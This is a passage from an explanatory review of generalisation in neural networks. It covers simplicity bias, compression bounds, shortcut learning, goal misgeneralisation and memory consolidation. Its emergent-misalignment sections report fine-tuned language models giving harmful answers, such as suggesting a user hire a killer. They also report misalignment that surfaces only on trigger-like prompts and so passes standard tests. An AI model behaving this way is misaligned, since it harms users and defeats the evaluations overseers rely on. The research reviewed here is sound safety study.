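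The bias towards simple functions was still strong in the wide-weight network, where the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But there were 10³⁸ functions in total, and their number grew too quickly with complexity for the bias to offset, so random networks mostly computed complex functions.

After training to zero error on 64 inputs, the wide-weight network did much worse than the narrow-weight one when the true function was simple. Over 1,000 random starts, the narrow-weight network most often found a function simpler than the true one, while the wide-weight network typically found a more complex one. The difference in performance shrank as the true function became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex functions. The no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect this, since a preference for simple functions can only help when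 the true function is fairly simple.

In another experiment, with 100 training inputs, they discarded every function above some maximum complexity. All the learners did best when this maximum equalled the complexity of the true function. As the maximum rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily, but the narrow-weight network's error hardly changed because it rarely chose the more complex functions. This answers the puzzle about capacity, at least for this small problem.

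They then asked how much of the result came from the training method. For a network with zero training error, the data only rule out functions that don't fit them, and the remaining functions keep the relative probabilities they had in the prior. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits *m* random training examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, the probability that it fits 64 examples is about 1 in 850. Mingard and colleagues combined these probabilities with the prior to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks would find. The predictions captured the main trends for both weight widths and for several true functions and training-set sizes.

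This suggests that most of the preference exists before training begins, in the architecture and the scale of the weights. An experiment cited in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) also supports this. Researchers drew random weights until a network happened to fit the training data, and the networks they found this way generalised about as well as trained ones.

Training can still add its own bias. It often includes a penalty on large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the overall size of the weights is already a strong preference for functions with short programs. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) split a network's error on new cases into three parts, which come from the data, incomplete optimisation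 and oscillations in the learned function. In their analysis, the oscillations can take much longer to die down than the training error. This would explain *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only after much more training. Mingard and colleagues also expect biases from the training method to matter a good deal in large language models.

They found the same pattern with photographs and with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A wider spread of initial weights and more layers made random networks compute more complex functions, and networks with these settings made more errors on new images after training. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target function more complex, the network more strongly biased towards simple functions lost some of its advantage. These problems are too large for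 the full calculation, so the evidence here rests on analogy with the small case.

The experiment in the small case also can't easily separate a preference for compressible functions from a preference for giving similar inputs similar answers. This is because widening the spread of the weights pushes the network into what physicists call a chaotic regime, where slightly different inputs lead to very different internal states. The two preferences go together for many datasets, but the difference matters for tabular data.

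### Preferring without forbidding

Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. A learner that can represent almost anything may still prefer some of the hypotheses that fit equally well. Wilson calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias*, and illustrates it with a curve

$$f(x)=\sum_j w_jx^j,$$

which the learner fits by minimising

$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j\gamma^jw_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1.$$

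The penalty grows with the power of *x*. If $\gamma=2$, a coefficient of 1 on *x* adds a penalty of 2, while the same coefficient on $x^{10}$ adds 1,024. When the data lie on a straight line, many wiggly curves also pass through every point, but the line has the smallest penalty. When the data are noise, the learner still fits them, using the higher powers despite their larger penalties. Wilson's curve with powers up to 150 gave reasonable fits to orderly data and could fit pure noise perfectly, like the networks in Zhang's experiment. In another comparison, a penalised curve with powers up to 15 did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised curve with the same powers, on both small and large datasets.

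A theorem that is decades old covers learners of this kind. Before seeing the data, give every hypothesis *h* a weight $P(h)$, so that the weights sum to at most 1. The *countable-hypothesis bound* states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where *n* is the number of independent training examples.

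For a single hypothesis $h$ chosen before seeing the data, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The proof allows each hypothesis a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$, which is larger for favoured hypotheses. Setting $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}=\delta P(h)$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the square root above. The weights $P(h)$ sum to at most 1, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one hypothesis is at most $\delta$.

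If a hypothesis that takes *K* bits to describe has the weight $2^{-K}$, this becomes the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, it allows a gap of about 0.06 for 100 bits and 0.19 for 1,000. If the 10,000 labels are random yes/no answers, a hypothesis that reproduces them all needs about 10,000 bits, because random labels can't be compressed. Its bound is then 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of tossing a coin. The bound therefore separates the two halves of Zhang's experiment, even though the network and its capacity are the same in both, because it depends on how far the trained hypothesis can be compressed.

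In practice, a researcher can train a network, compress it, and use the size of the compressed file as the number of bits. Wilson reports one such calculation for a network with millions of weights, which found with at least 95 per cent confidence that its error on CIFAR-10 was no more than 16.6 per cent. Guessing at random among its ten classes would be wrong 90 per cent of the time.

Larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, which helps explain why adding weights can reduce the error on new cases. Wilson tentatively attributes this to *flat* solutions, where many weights can change slightly without affecting the fit. Flat solutions need less precision to write down, and they make up a larger share of the possible weight settings in larger networks, so training reaches them more easily. But flatness can't be the full explanation, because some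 flat solutions generalise badly and some sharp ones generalise well, as Wang and colleagues note.

### How much bias does a task need?

A preference for simple functions can be stronger or weaker, and some tasks need more help than others. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, measure this in bits. They start with a broad space of hypotheses and consider those that training has already fitted to the examples. The inductive bias a task needs is then

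$$I=-\log_2\Pr(\text{test error of a random fitted hypothesis}\le\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate one wants to reach. If half of the fitted hypotheses are good enough, the task needs one more bit of guidance, and if one in 1,024 is good enough, it needs ten.

They compared the space of *kernel* predictors with the space of trained nine-layer neural networks. Kernel predictors are very flexible functions for which the similarity of two inputs depends only on the distance between them. The table gives the estimates in bits.

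| Task | Kernel predictors | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling an inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Recognising a written character from one example (Omniglot) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Choosing a neural network thus supplies most of the guidance needed for the digits and the photographs, but only about a third of that needed for the single-example task. Boopathy and colleagues explain that this task requires comparing a new character with a handful of labelled ones, and that an ordinary network, unlike methods designed for learning from a few examples, has no built-in tendency to make that comparison.

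The order of the tasks is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Even 37.6 bits corresponds to one success in about 200 billion fitted networks, far more than anyone could train. Boopathy and colleagues instead fitted a standard statistical curve to the errors of the hypotheses they sampled, and used its extreme tail to estimate the probability of success. For the kernel predictors, they had to extrapolate to probabilities around $2^{-2568}$. An earlier method gave an upper limit of about 10¹⁶ bits for the digits, so the estimates also depend heavily on the method and the space of hypotheses.

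### Photographs and tables

Photographs have a structure, described in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, that suits the networks' preferences. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness because they usually belong to the same object, and abrupt changes occur mainly at the edges of objects. The statistics of photographs are also much the same at different magnifications, as physicists found in the 1990s from pictures taken in a New Jersey park. Few photographs are ambiguous between categories such as cat and dog. A learner that favours functions without large, sudden changes will often be right about such data.

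A table of customers or patients may have none of these properties. Its columns have no natural neighbours, and a small change in one entry can make a large difference to the answer. For example, electricity demand may drop sharply from Friday to Saturday, even though the numbers representing those days differ by only one.

Neural networks have often been less accurate than *decision trees* on data arranged in tables. A decision tree splits the data by a series of questions such as "is the day later than Friday?", so it can represent sudden jumps. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) smoothed the values to be predicted in the training data to test whether these jumps mattered. Even light smoothing made the trees markedly less accurate but barely affected the networks. The trees had evidently been using irregular patterns that the networks had not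 learned.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, altered the bias by changing the network's *activation function*. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and applies this function to the total. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers used a program to search for better functions, with few constraints on their shape. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to reduce the error on held-back data. To measure complexity, they moved in a straight line from one training example to another and added up how much the network's output changed along the way.

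For image classification, the search for better activation functions gained almost nothing over ReLU. Starting from ReLU, it found a smooth variant very close to one already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate function for each column worked best and sometimes beat the trees. The improved networks had sharp boundaries, as trees do, and computed more complex functions than the ReLU networks. But the best level of complexity varied between datasets. On some, a simple function was best and ReLU did quite well.

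How one poses a task can matter as much as its subject. Teney and colleagues used the same image collections but had the network output the class as a number on a scale instead of choosing among ten labels. ReLU networks did worse on this version, and learned activation functions now clearly improved the results. ReLU networks were an even worse match for arithmetic with remainders, in which the answer keeps cycling as the inputs grow. Across 22 such tasks, a single activation function learned for all of them averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

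These experiments used small, plain networks, so they don't show that a modern system would fail on the same tables. *TabPFN* (2022) describes a network built for small tables, with a preference for simple accounts of which columns cause which. The functions it learns are rather smooth, although it fits more complex ones when it has many examples. So smoothness doesn't always hurt performance on tables, and a preference for simplicity can work there if it concerns causes.

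### Is simplicity the explanation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simpler explanations, does not support the claim that neural networks generalise well because training finds simple functions. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole set of hypotheses, so they give the same guarantee for a small set of very complicated functions as for an equally small set of simple ones. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the single function that training returns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good generalisation.

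The countable-hypothesis bound holds for any weights, so it isn't such a theorem, although it looks like one. Suppose someone picks a very complicated function before seeing the data and gives it a weight of one half. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, its true error will exceed its training error by at most 0.016, a far better guarantee than the 100-bit hypothesis gets. The function gets this guarantee because it was given a large weight in advance, and simple functions benefit only because Wilson assigns the weights by length. The complicated function will almost certainly fit the data badly, so its guarantee is worthless. The bound doesn't explain why short hypotheses fit real data well.

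Wilson answers that real data are themselves biased towards low complexity, as Goldblum and colleagues found when they compressed the labels of real datasets. Their finding is good evidence, and it makes the bound useful for certifying a particular network. But the bias is still an assumption about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues say the explanation needs such an assumption, which the name "simplicity" tends to hide.

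Mingard and colleagues also suggest a link between their prior and the scheme that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length and is often presented as an ideal form of inductive reasoning. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that any predictor one can run depends on a particular, computable measure of length, so calling a network's prior a stand-in for "the" universal preference for simplicity explains little. Mingard and colleagues did get similar results with other measures of complexity, so their finding doesn't depend on one compression method. But those measures may not be the right ones for tables or arithmetic.

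One way to fill the gap is to say that the world is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim hard to believe. Mingard and colleagues are tempted to infer it from the success of neural networks, but then it would be useless for explaining that success. Some of the simplicity may also come from how people choose, label and clean their data. The remaining option is to explain success one domain at a time, using facts such as the similar brightness of neighbouring pixels.

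The experiments support this last option. Mingard and colleagues showed that a stronger preference for simple functions helps when the true function is simple, and Teney and colleagues found real tasks for which a weaker preference works better. A domain-by-domain explanation gives up on a single principle, but it can be tested, since it implies that networks will do worse on data without the relevant structure. It is less helpful to someone with a new dataset because, according to Teney and colleagues, predicting before training whether a given network will suit the data is an open problem.

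## Why can a rule pass every test and still be the wrong one?

Developers usually judge a network by its test error, but two different rules can have the same test error. In the wood where the mushroom learner trained, the red mushrooms are exactly the ones that smell bitter, so "red is poisonous" and "bitter is poisonous" both get a perfect score on any test basket from that wood, however large.

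Rare exceptions may not reveal that a rule is wrong. Suppose a colour rule classes every brown mushroom as safe, but one mushroom in 1,000 is brown, bitter and deadly. A random test basket of 1,000 mushrooms has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of these. If it contains one and the rule gets only that one wrong, the rule still scores 99.9 per cent, despite classing a deadly mushroom as safe.

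D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-back data. They trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Their accuracy on the ordinary test was almost identical, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

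The average fell to 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the altered images. Two of the networks disagreed on about half of the photographs that showed objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

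All 50 networks shared most of the fall in accuracy, so the seed explains only part of it. But the networks did not all have the same faults, as they should have if the training photographs had simply led them to one bad rule. Networks of a larger type, already trained on a much bigger collection, scored 86.2 per cent on the ordinary test, and their scores also varied far more on some of the altered photographs than on that test.

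A rule that passes such a test can rely on the wrong feature, as the colour rule does. It can also have the wrong scope, covering more or fewer cases than the trainers intended. If the learner acts instead of just labelling things, it may competently pursue the wrong goal. These descriptions overlap, but they come from quite different experiments.

### The wrong feature

A *shortcut* is a rule that fits the training data through a feature that stops predicting the answer elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have provided information that the rest of the picture lacked, and if so, the most accurate rule for those photographs had to use it. But the ink would be missing for a patient no doctor had examined. The colour rule is a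 different kind of shortcut. A rule based on smell would be just as accurate in the training wood, so only the learner's inductive bias can favour colour there.

Simplicity bias can lead a learner to the wrong rule when a shortcut is simpler than the right one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments on data in which several features each predicted the answer perfectly. In one experiment, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Scrambling all the complex features left the trained network's performance perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. The network had enough examples and capacity to learn the complex features but did not use them.

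Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a learner should abandon a shortcut. Like Goldblum and colleagues, they add the bits needed to describe a hypothesis *h* to those still needed to recover the data *D* once one has it:

$$L(h)+L(D\mid h).$$

Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right on 90 per cent of training examples, while the true rule takes 500 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the true rule needs fewer bits in total after roughly 1,045 examples. If the shortcut is right on every training example, it needs no corrections, so it will take fewer bits than the true rule however much data of the same kind is added.

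More data can also do harm. A complicated cue may help slightly in training but be unreliable elsewhere. In a small dataset, describing the cue takes more space than it saves in describing the data, but in a large dataset it may save more than it takes. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from feature to feature in the same order as an ideal compressor. This helps explain shortcut learning, since the preference for simplicity that helps a network find a true rule also leads it to a false rule when the false rule is simpler.

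Language models can learn shortcuts from grammar. For *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. They gave each type of fact its own fixed sequence of parts of speech and worded every sentence neutrally, with phrasing like "X has an association with Y". They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available language model. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

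The three models completed 92 to 94 per cent of the facts correctly when given the pattern from training, but only 40 to 51 per cent when given a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. The largest model did worst with the wrong pattern. Replacing key words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same.

The design made this shortcut hard to avoid, because the wording was neutral and the pattern was the main clue to the type of fact in the sentence. Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models as released. When they reworded requests to judge the mood of a tweet, OLMo-2's accuracy was 85 per cent for familiar patterns and 48 per cent for others, while GPT-4o's was 69 and 36 per cent. But they had counted a pattern as familiar only if the model already answered correctly when it was used, so some drop was likely anyway. They call the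 GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know whether OpenAI trained that model on the relevant data.

### The wrong scope

Examples rarely determine how broadly a learner should generalise from them. Suppose a language model trains on answers that contain insecure code. Both "write insecure code" and "harm the user without saying so" fit these examples, and the two rules lead to different answers only when somebody asks about something other than code.

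Jan Betley and colleagues carried out this experiment in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*. It also gave *misaligned* answers, meaning harmful ones that conflict with what its developers intended, to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. One answer suggested that someone who was tired of their husband hire a killer. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a newer model, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

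Betley's team gave the name *emergent misalignment* to broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Their main test had eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Follow-up studies commonly count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

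The comparison groups suggest that the insecure code alone was not responsible for this effect. Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for them for educational purposes. This makes sense if the model learns from the whole exchange, because giving people insecure code they requested for a class doesn't fit the rule "harm the user without saying so".

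However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers if the test question also mentioned an educational purpose. They then looked for other cases where the standard questions don't reveal what a model has learned.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty per cent of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some to questions connected to the sea, even when they weren't about recipes. Its answers were misaligned 4.3 per cent of the time on a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent of the time on one about being bored on a fishing trip.

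A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, so anyone who ran only that test would have passed the model. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 25 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

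Training on good behaviour can also generalise too narrowly. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then look aligned on the standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers when programming cues made a question resemble the original code tasks.

### How robust is emergent misalignment?

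Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, argue that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage reproduced the misalignment. In the second, just 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and the model stayed aligned when it was trained on risky advice again.

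This apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the third stage made the model misaligned again. Length therefore explains much of the quick and lasting recovery, but the original misalignment was still real, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments used one model and mainly one dataset, so they can't show how often answer length has distorted other results.

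The form of the training data matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The advice versions produced more misalignment than the code versions, with an average difference of 52.5 per cent. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that form also matters for examples placed in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. When harmful financial advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, 32.4 per cent of the new answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7 per cent when the same text appeared as documents to read.

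Li and colleagues also tried to predict where the misalignment would appear. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training prompts in the original model's internal representation. After the training, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. These correlations used averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the prediction is weaker for a single prompt. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) adds that the kind of task matters more than the topic. A model that learned from bad tutoring in one subject was still misaligned as a tutor in other subjects, but was much less misaligned when asked to do a different job.

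Some of the measured misalignment may have little to do with harmful content. *Position* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, including odd tastes in art and music, gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 5.9 per cent of the time. An earlier study had reported 4 per cent after training on deliberately insecure code. This fits Giordani's explanation that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and doesn't teach anything new. In Giordani's tests, a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave a violent sentence about as high a probability as it had before its safety training. But erosion alone doesn't explain why the misalignment follows the form of the training prompts so closely.

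These results are compatible. The critics reproduced the effect, so narrow fine-tuning can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. But Betley's 20 per cent comes from one model, one dataset and a handful of questions, so it doesn't measure how far such lessons spread in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that any single rate also depends on the judge and the cut-off, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. A low rate can also mislead, since Dubiński's models had almost perfect scores until the questions resembled their training data. The best-supported reading is that the lesson spreads to prompts that resemble the training prompts in form and task, which can include many topics nobody had in mind.

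### The wrong goal

In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent learns from rewards for its actions. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end. When they later moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

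"Reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, just as the colour and smell rules give the same answers in the training wood. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it capably pursues a different goal, rather than because it gets stuck.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two probabilities for the agent's path $\tau$. One, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is an average over agents that each pursue some goal. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is an average over arbitrary fixed ways of behaving. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and, on average over the agent's paths,

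$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a test in a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The path of an agent that got stuck after its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

The test with the moved coin doesn't show whether the agent's wrong goal is to go right or to reach the wall that the coin always stood beside. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "go right". But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different rules.

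In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the trainers wanted, because nothing in the training favoured either colour or shape.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough. But Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to find cheese in a maze kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training. So the amount of variation an agent needs differs from task to task.

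Later work has studied the problem more systematically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) confirms that agents with low reward were still skilfully pursuing a substitute goal, so their low reward was not simple incompetence. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and examines whether an agent's training predicts its behaviour.

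Language models can fail in a similar way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly when they are labelled A and refuses when they are labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but on identical questions labelled B it fell from 40 per cent to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice.

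A simplified model of the training shows why. Let $w_i$ be the share of responses that come from character *i*, $r_i$ that character's average reward, and $\bar R=\sum_i w_ir_i$ the overall average. If each share depends on an adjustable score $\eta_i$ through $w_i=e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, then training changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i(r_i-\bar R).$$

Training eventually eliminates characters that earn less than the maximum reward. If two characters tie for the maximum while others earn less, the one with the larger initial share gains faster, so its lead grows. Training can therefore amplify whatever preference the learner started with between two goals, even when both earn the same reward.

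Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in this failure, so their result shows that it can happen, not how often it does. In another version, they labelled the questions with years. Training on questions labelled 2025 improved the model's answers for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions fixed the underperformance for that year but didn't improve the answers for 2027.

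## When should a learner extend a pattern, and when should it store the case?

A shortcut or a wrong goal does harm because the learner applies it to new cases. A learner that only stored its training cases would avoid that harm, but it would have no answer for anything new. Most learners need to extend some patterns and store some cases. English speakers add "-ed" to verbs they have never heard, and they remember that the past tense of "go" is "went".

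How far to extend a pattern depends on how much of it will repeat. Suppose a forager compares spots in a wood. Some spots are better than others year after year, but luck also affects each harvest and doesn't carry over. Let *S* be the variance of the lasting differences between spots, and *V* the variance of the luck. If the forager adopts a fraction *a* of this year's difference as an estimate of the lasting one, the expected squared error is

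$$(1-a)^2S+a^2V.$$

The first term comes from the real difference that the forager leaves out, and the second from the luck that the forager lets in. The sum is lowest at

$$a=\frac{S}{S+V}.$$

If *V* = 4*S*, the best fraction is 0.2, so after a harvest of 50 mushrooms more than average, the forager should expect ten more than average next year. The expected error is then 0.8*S*, compared with *S* if the forager ignores the harvest and 4*S* if the forager adopts the whole difference.

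The forager can still write "50 more than average" in a notebook. That record is exact whatever the best value of *a*, so a learner that stores cases separately can keep the full difference of 50 while treating only a fifth of it as a pattern.

### Memories that stay in the notebook

The brain may work in a similar way. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside it, records new experiences quickly. Over time, some memories come to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which learns slowly. Neuroscientists call this *systems consolidation*. A growing number of experiments have found memories that always depend on the hippocampus, contrary to the standard theory that every memory eventually moves to the neocortex.

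Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, propose that memories consolidate only as far as this improves generalisation. Their model has three networks. A "teacher" stands for the environment and produces examples by the formula

$$y=\bar w\cdot x+\varepsilon,$$

where *x* is a list of 100 inputs, $\bar w$ a fixed list of weights and $\varepsilon$ random noise. A "student", which stands for the neocortex, has 100 weights of its own. They start at zero, and training changes them gradually to reduce the student's errors. A "notebook" of 2,000 units stands for the hippocampus. It stores each example after one exposure, then replays stored examples at random to train the student.

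The researchers stored 100 examples and varied the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the variance of the teacher's weights divided by that of the noise. Without noise, the student's error on new cases kept falling as replay continued, and the student eventually recalled every example. At a ratio of 4, the error fell and then rose as the student began to fit the noise. At a ratio of 0.05, even a little replay could increase the error.

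In the forager's problem, full adoption would be nearly harmless at a ratio of 4, with an error of 0.25*S* against a minimum of 0.2*S*. It harms the student more because the student has as many examples as weights. Fitting every example then requires very finely tuned weights, so removing a small training error can require a drastic change in them. Sun and colleagues found that overfitting is worst with this amount of data.

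When replay stopped at the point of lowest error, the student network generalised almost as well as the examples allowed but could not recall them all. The notebook network could still recall them, but on its own it did poorly on new cases, because a new input with 100 features is almost always far from every stored one. Using both networks helped most when the data were limited but fairly predictable. With plentiful data, the student could learn directly from experience and hardly needed replay.

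Noise in this theory is whatever the student can't predict. If the teacher follows a complicated formula the student can't represent, or uses inputs the student can't observe, the unexplained part has the same effect as random noise. An arbitrary fact can still be predictable. Nothing about France makes Paris its capital, but the association holds every time, so on this theory it belongs in the neocortex. The colour of a father's shirt on a day at the lake doesn't belong there, although it may remain part of the memory of that day.

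The theory fits several findings about memory loss. After damage to the hippocampus, some people lose recent memories more than old ones, some lose both equally, and some lose neither. The standard theory predicts only the first pattern. In Sun and colleagues' model, highly predictable experiences produce the first pattern, unpredictable experiences produce the second, and extensive earlier learning can produce the third. Many patients without a working hippocampus can indeed recall old public events and famous faces, but most cannot recall specific episodes from their own lives.

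Experiments on rodents show a similar split. After receiving a shock in one cage, some mice later feared similar cages, while others continued to tell those cages apart from the original. Only the second group needed the hippocampus to recall the original cage, as one would expect if the first group had consolidated a general pattern.

Sun and colleagues call the match between their theory and past experiments inconclusive, because nobody yet knows how to measure predictability in an arbitrary experiment. A researcher who labels an experience "predictable" because it consolidated could make the theory fit almost any result. A better test sets the predictability in advance. In one brain-imaging experiment, people learned to match faces to positions on a screen. Half of the positions followed a hidden rule, and the other half were random. Over time, activity in a face-processing area became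 more closely linked to activity in a spatial area for the rule-based positions, and less closely linked for the random ones.

The theory also leaves open how a brain would know when to stop. Sun and colleagues tried three methods in simulation:

- holding back some stored examples and stopping when the student's error on them began to rise
- estimating the signal-to-noise ratio statistically from the examples
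- using the student's initial learning speed, which is higher when the data are more predictable

All three worked reasonably well, but the researchers don't expect the brain to use them as described. For instance, it would be surprising if the brain set aside some memories and never learned from them. If it instead judged predictability by frequency, it would consolidate falsehoods it heard often.

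A memory that stays in the hippocampus can still support generalisation later. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a new co-worker whose velvet dress reminds you of a college friend who wore velvet and loved opera, so you wonder whether the co-worker likes opera too. You can make this connection without having formed a rule about velvet beforehand. Taylor and colleagues began collaborating to decide whether people generalise from merged summaries or by combining separate memories when a question comes up, and concluded that both probably happen. Learners who combine memories on demand don't have to guess in advance which ones will matter together.

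### Consolidating what the learner can already recall

Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2024), in *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, describe a simpler mechanism for selecting memories. They divide the connections between neurons into a short-term store and a long-term store. Each experience proposes a pattern of connection strengths, $w^*$, and the short-term store adjusts towards it. Its *recall* of the experience is the overlap between the proposed pattern and its present strengths:

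$$r=w_{\text{short}}\cdot w^*_{\text{short}}.$$

The long-term store changes only if *r* reaches a threshold $\theta$, so an experience can have a lasting effect only if it resembles something recent.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 experiences belong to a recurring pattern and the rest are unrelated one-offs. The overlaps for one-offs roughly follow a bell curve. If the threshold is three standard deviations above its centre, about 13 one-offs will pass. If only a tenth of the recurring experiences pass, ten will reach the long-term store. They will make up over 40 per cent of the experiences there, compared with 1 per cent of all experiences. The gate rejects most of the useful experiences, but this matters little because the pattern will recur.

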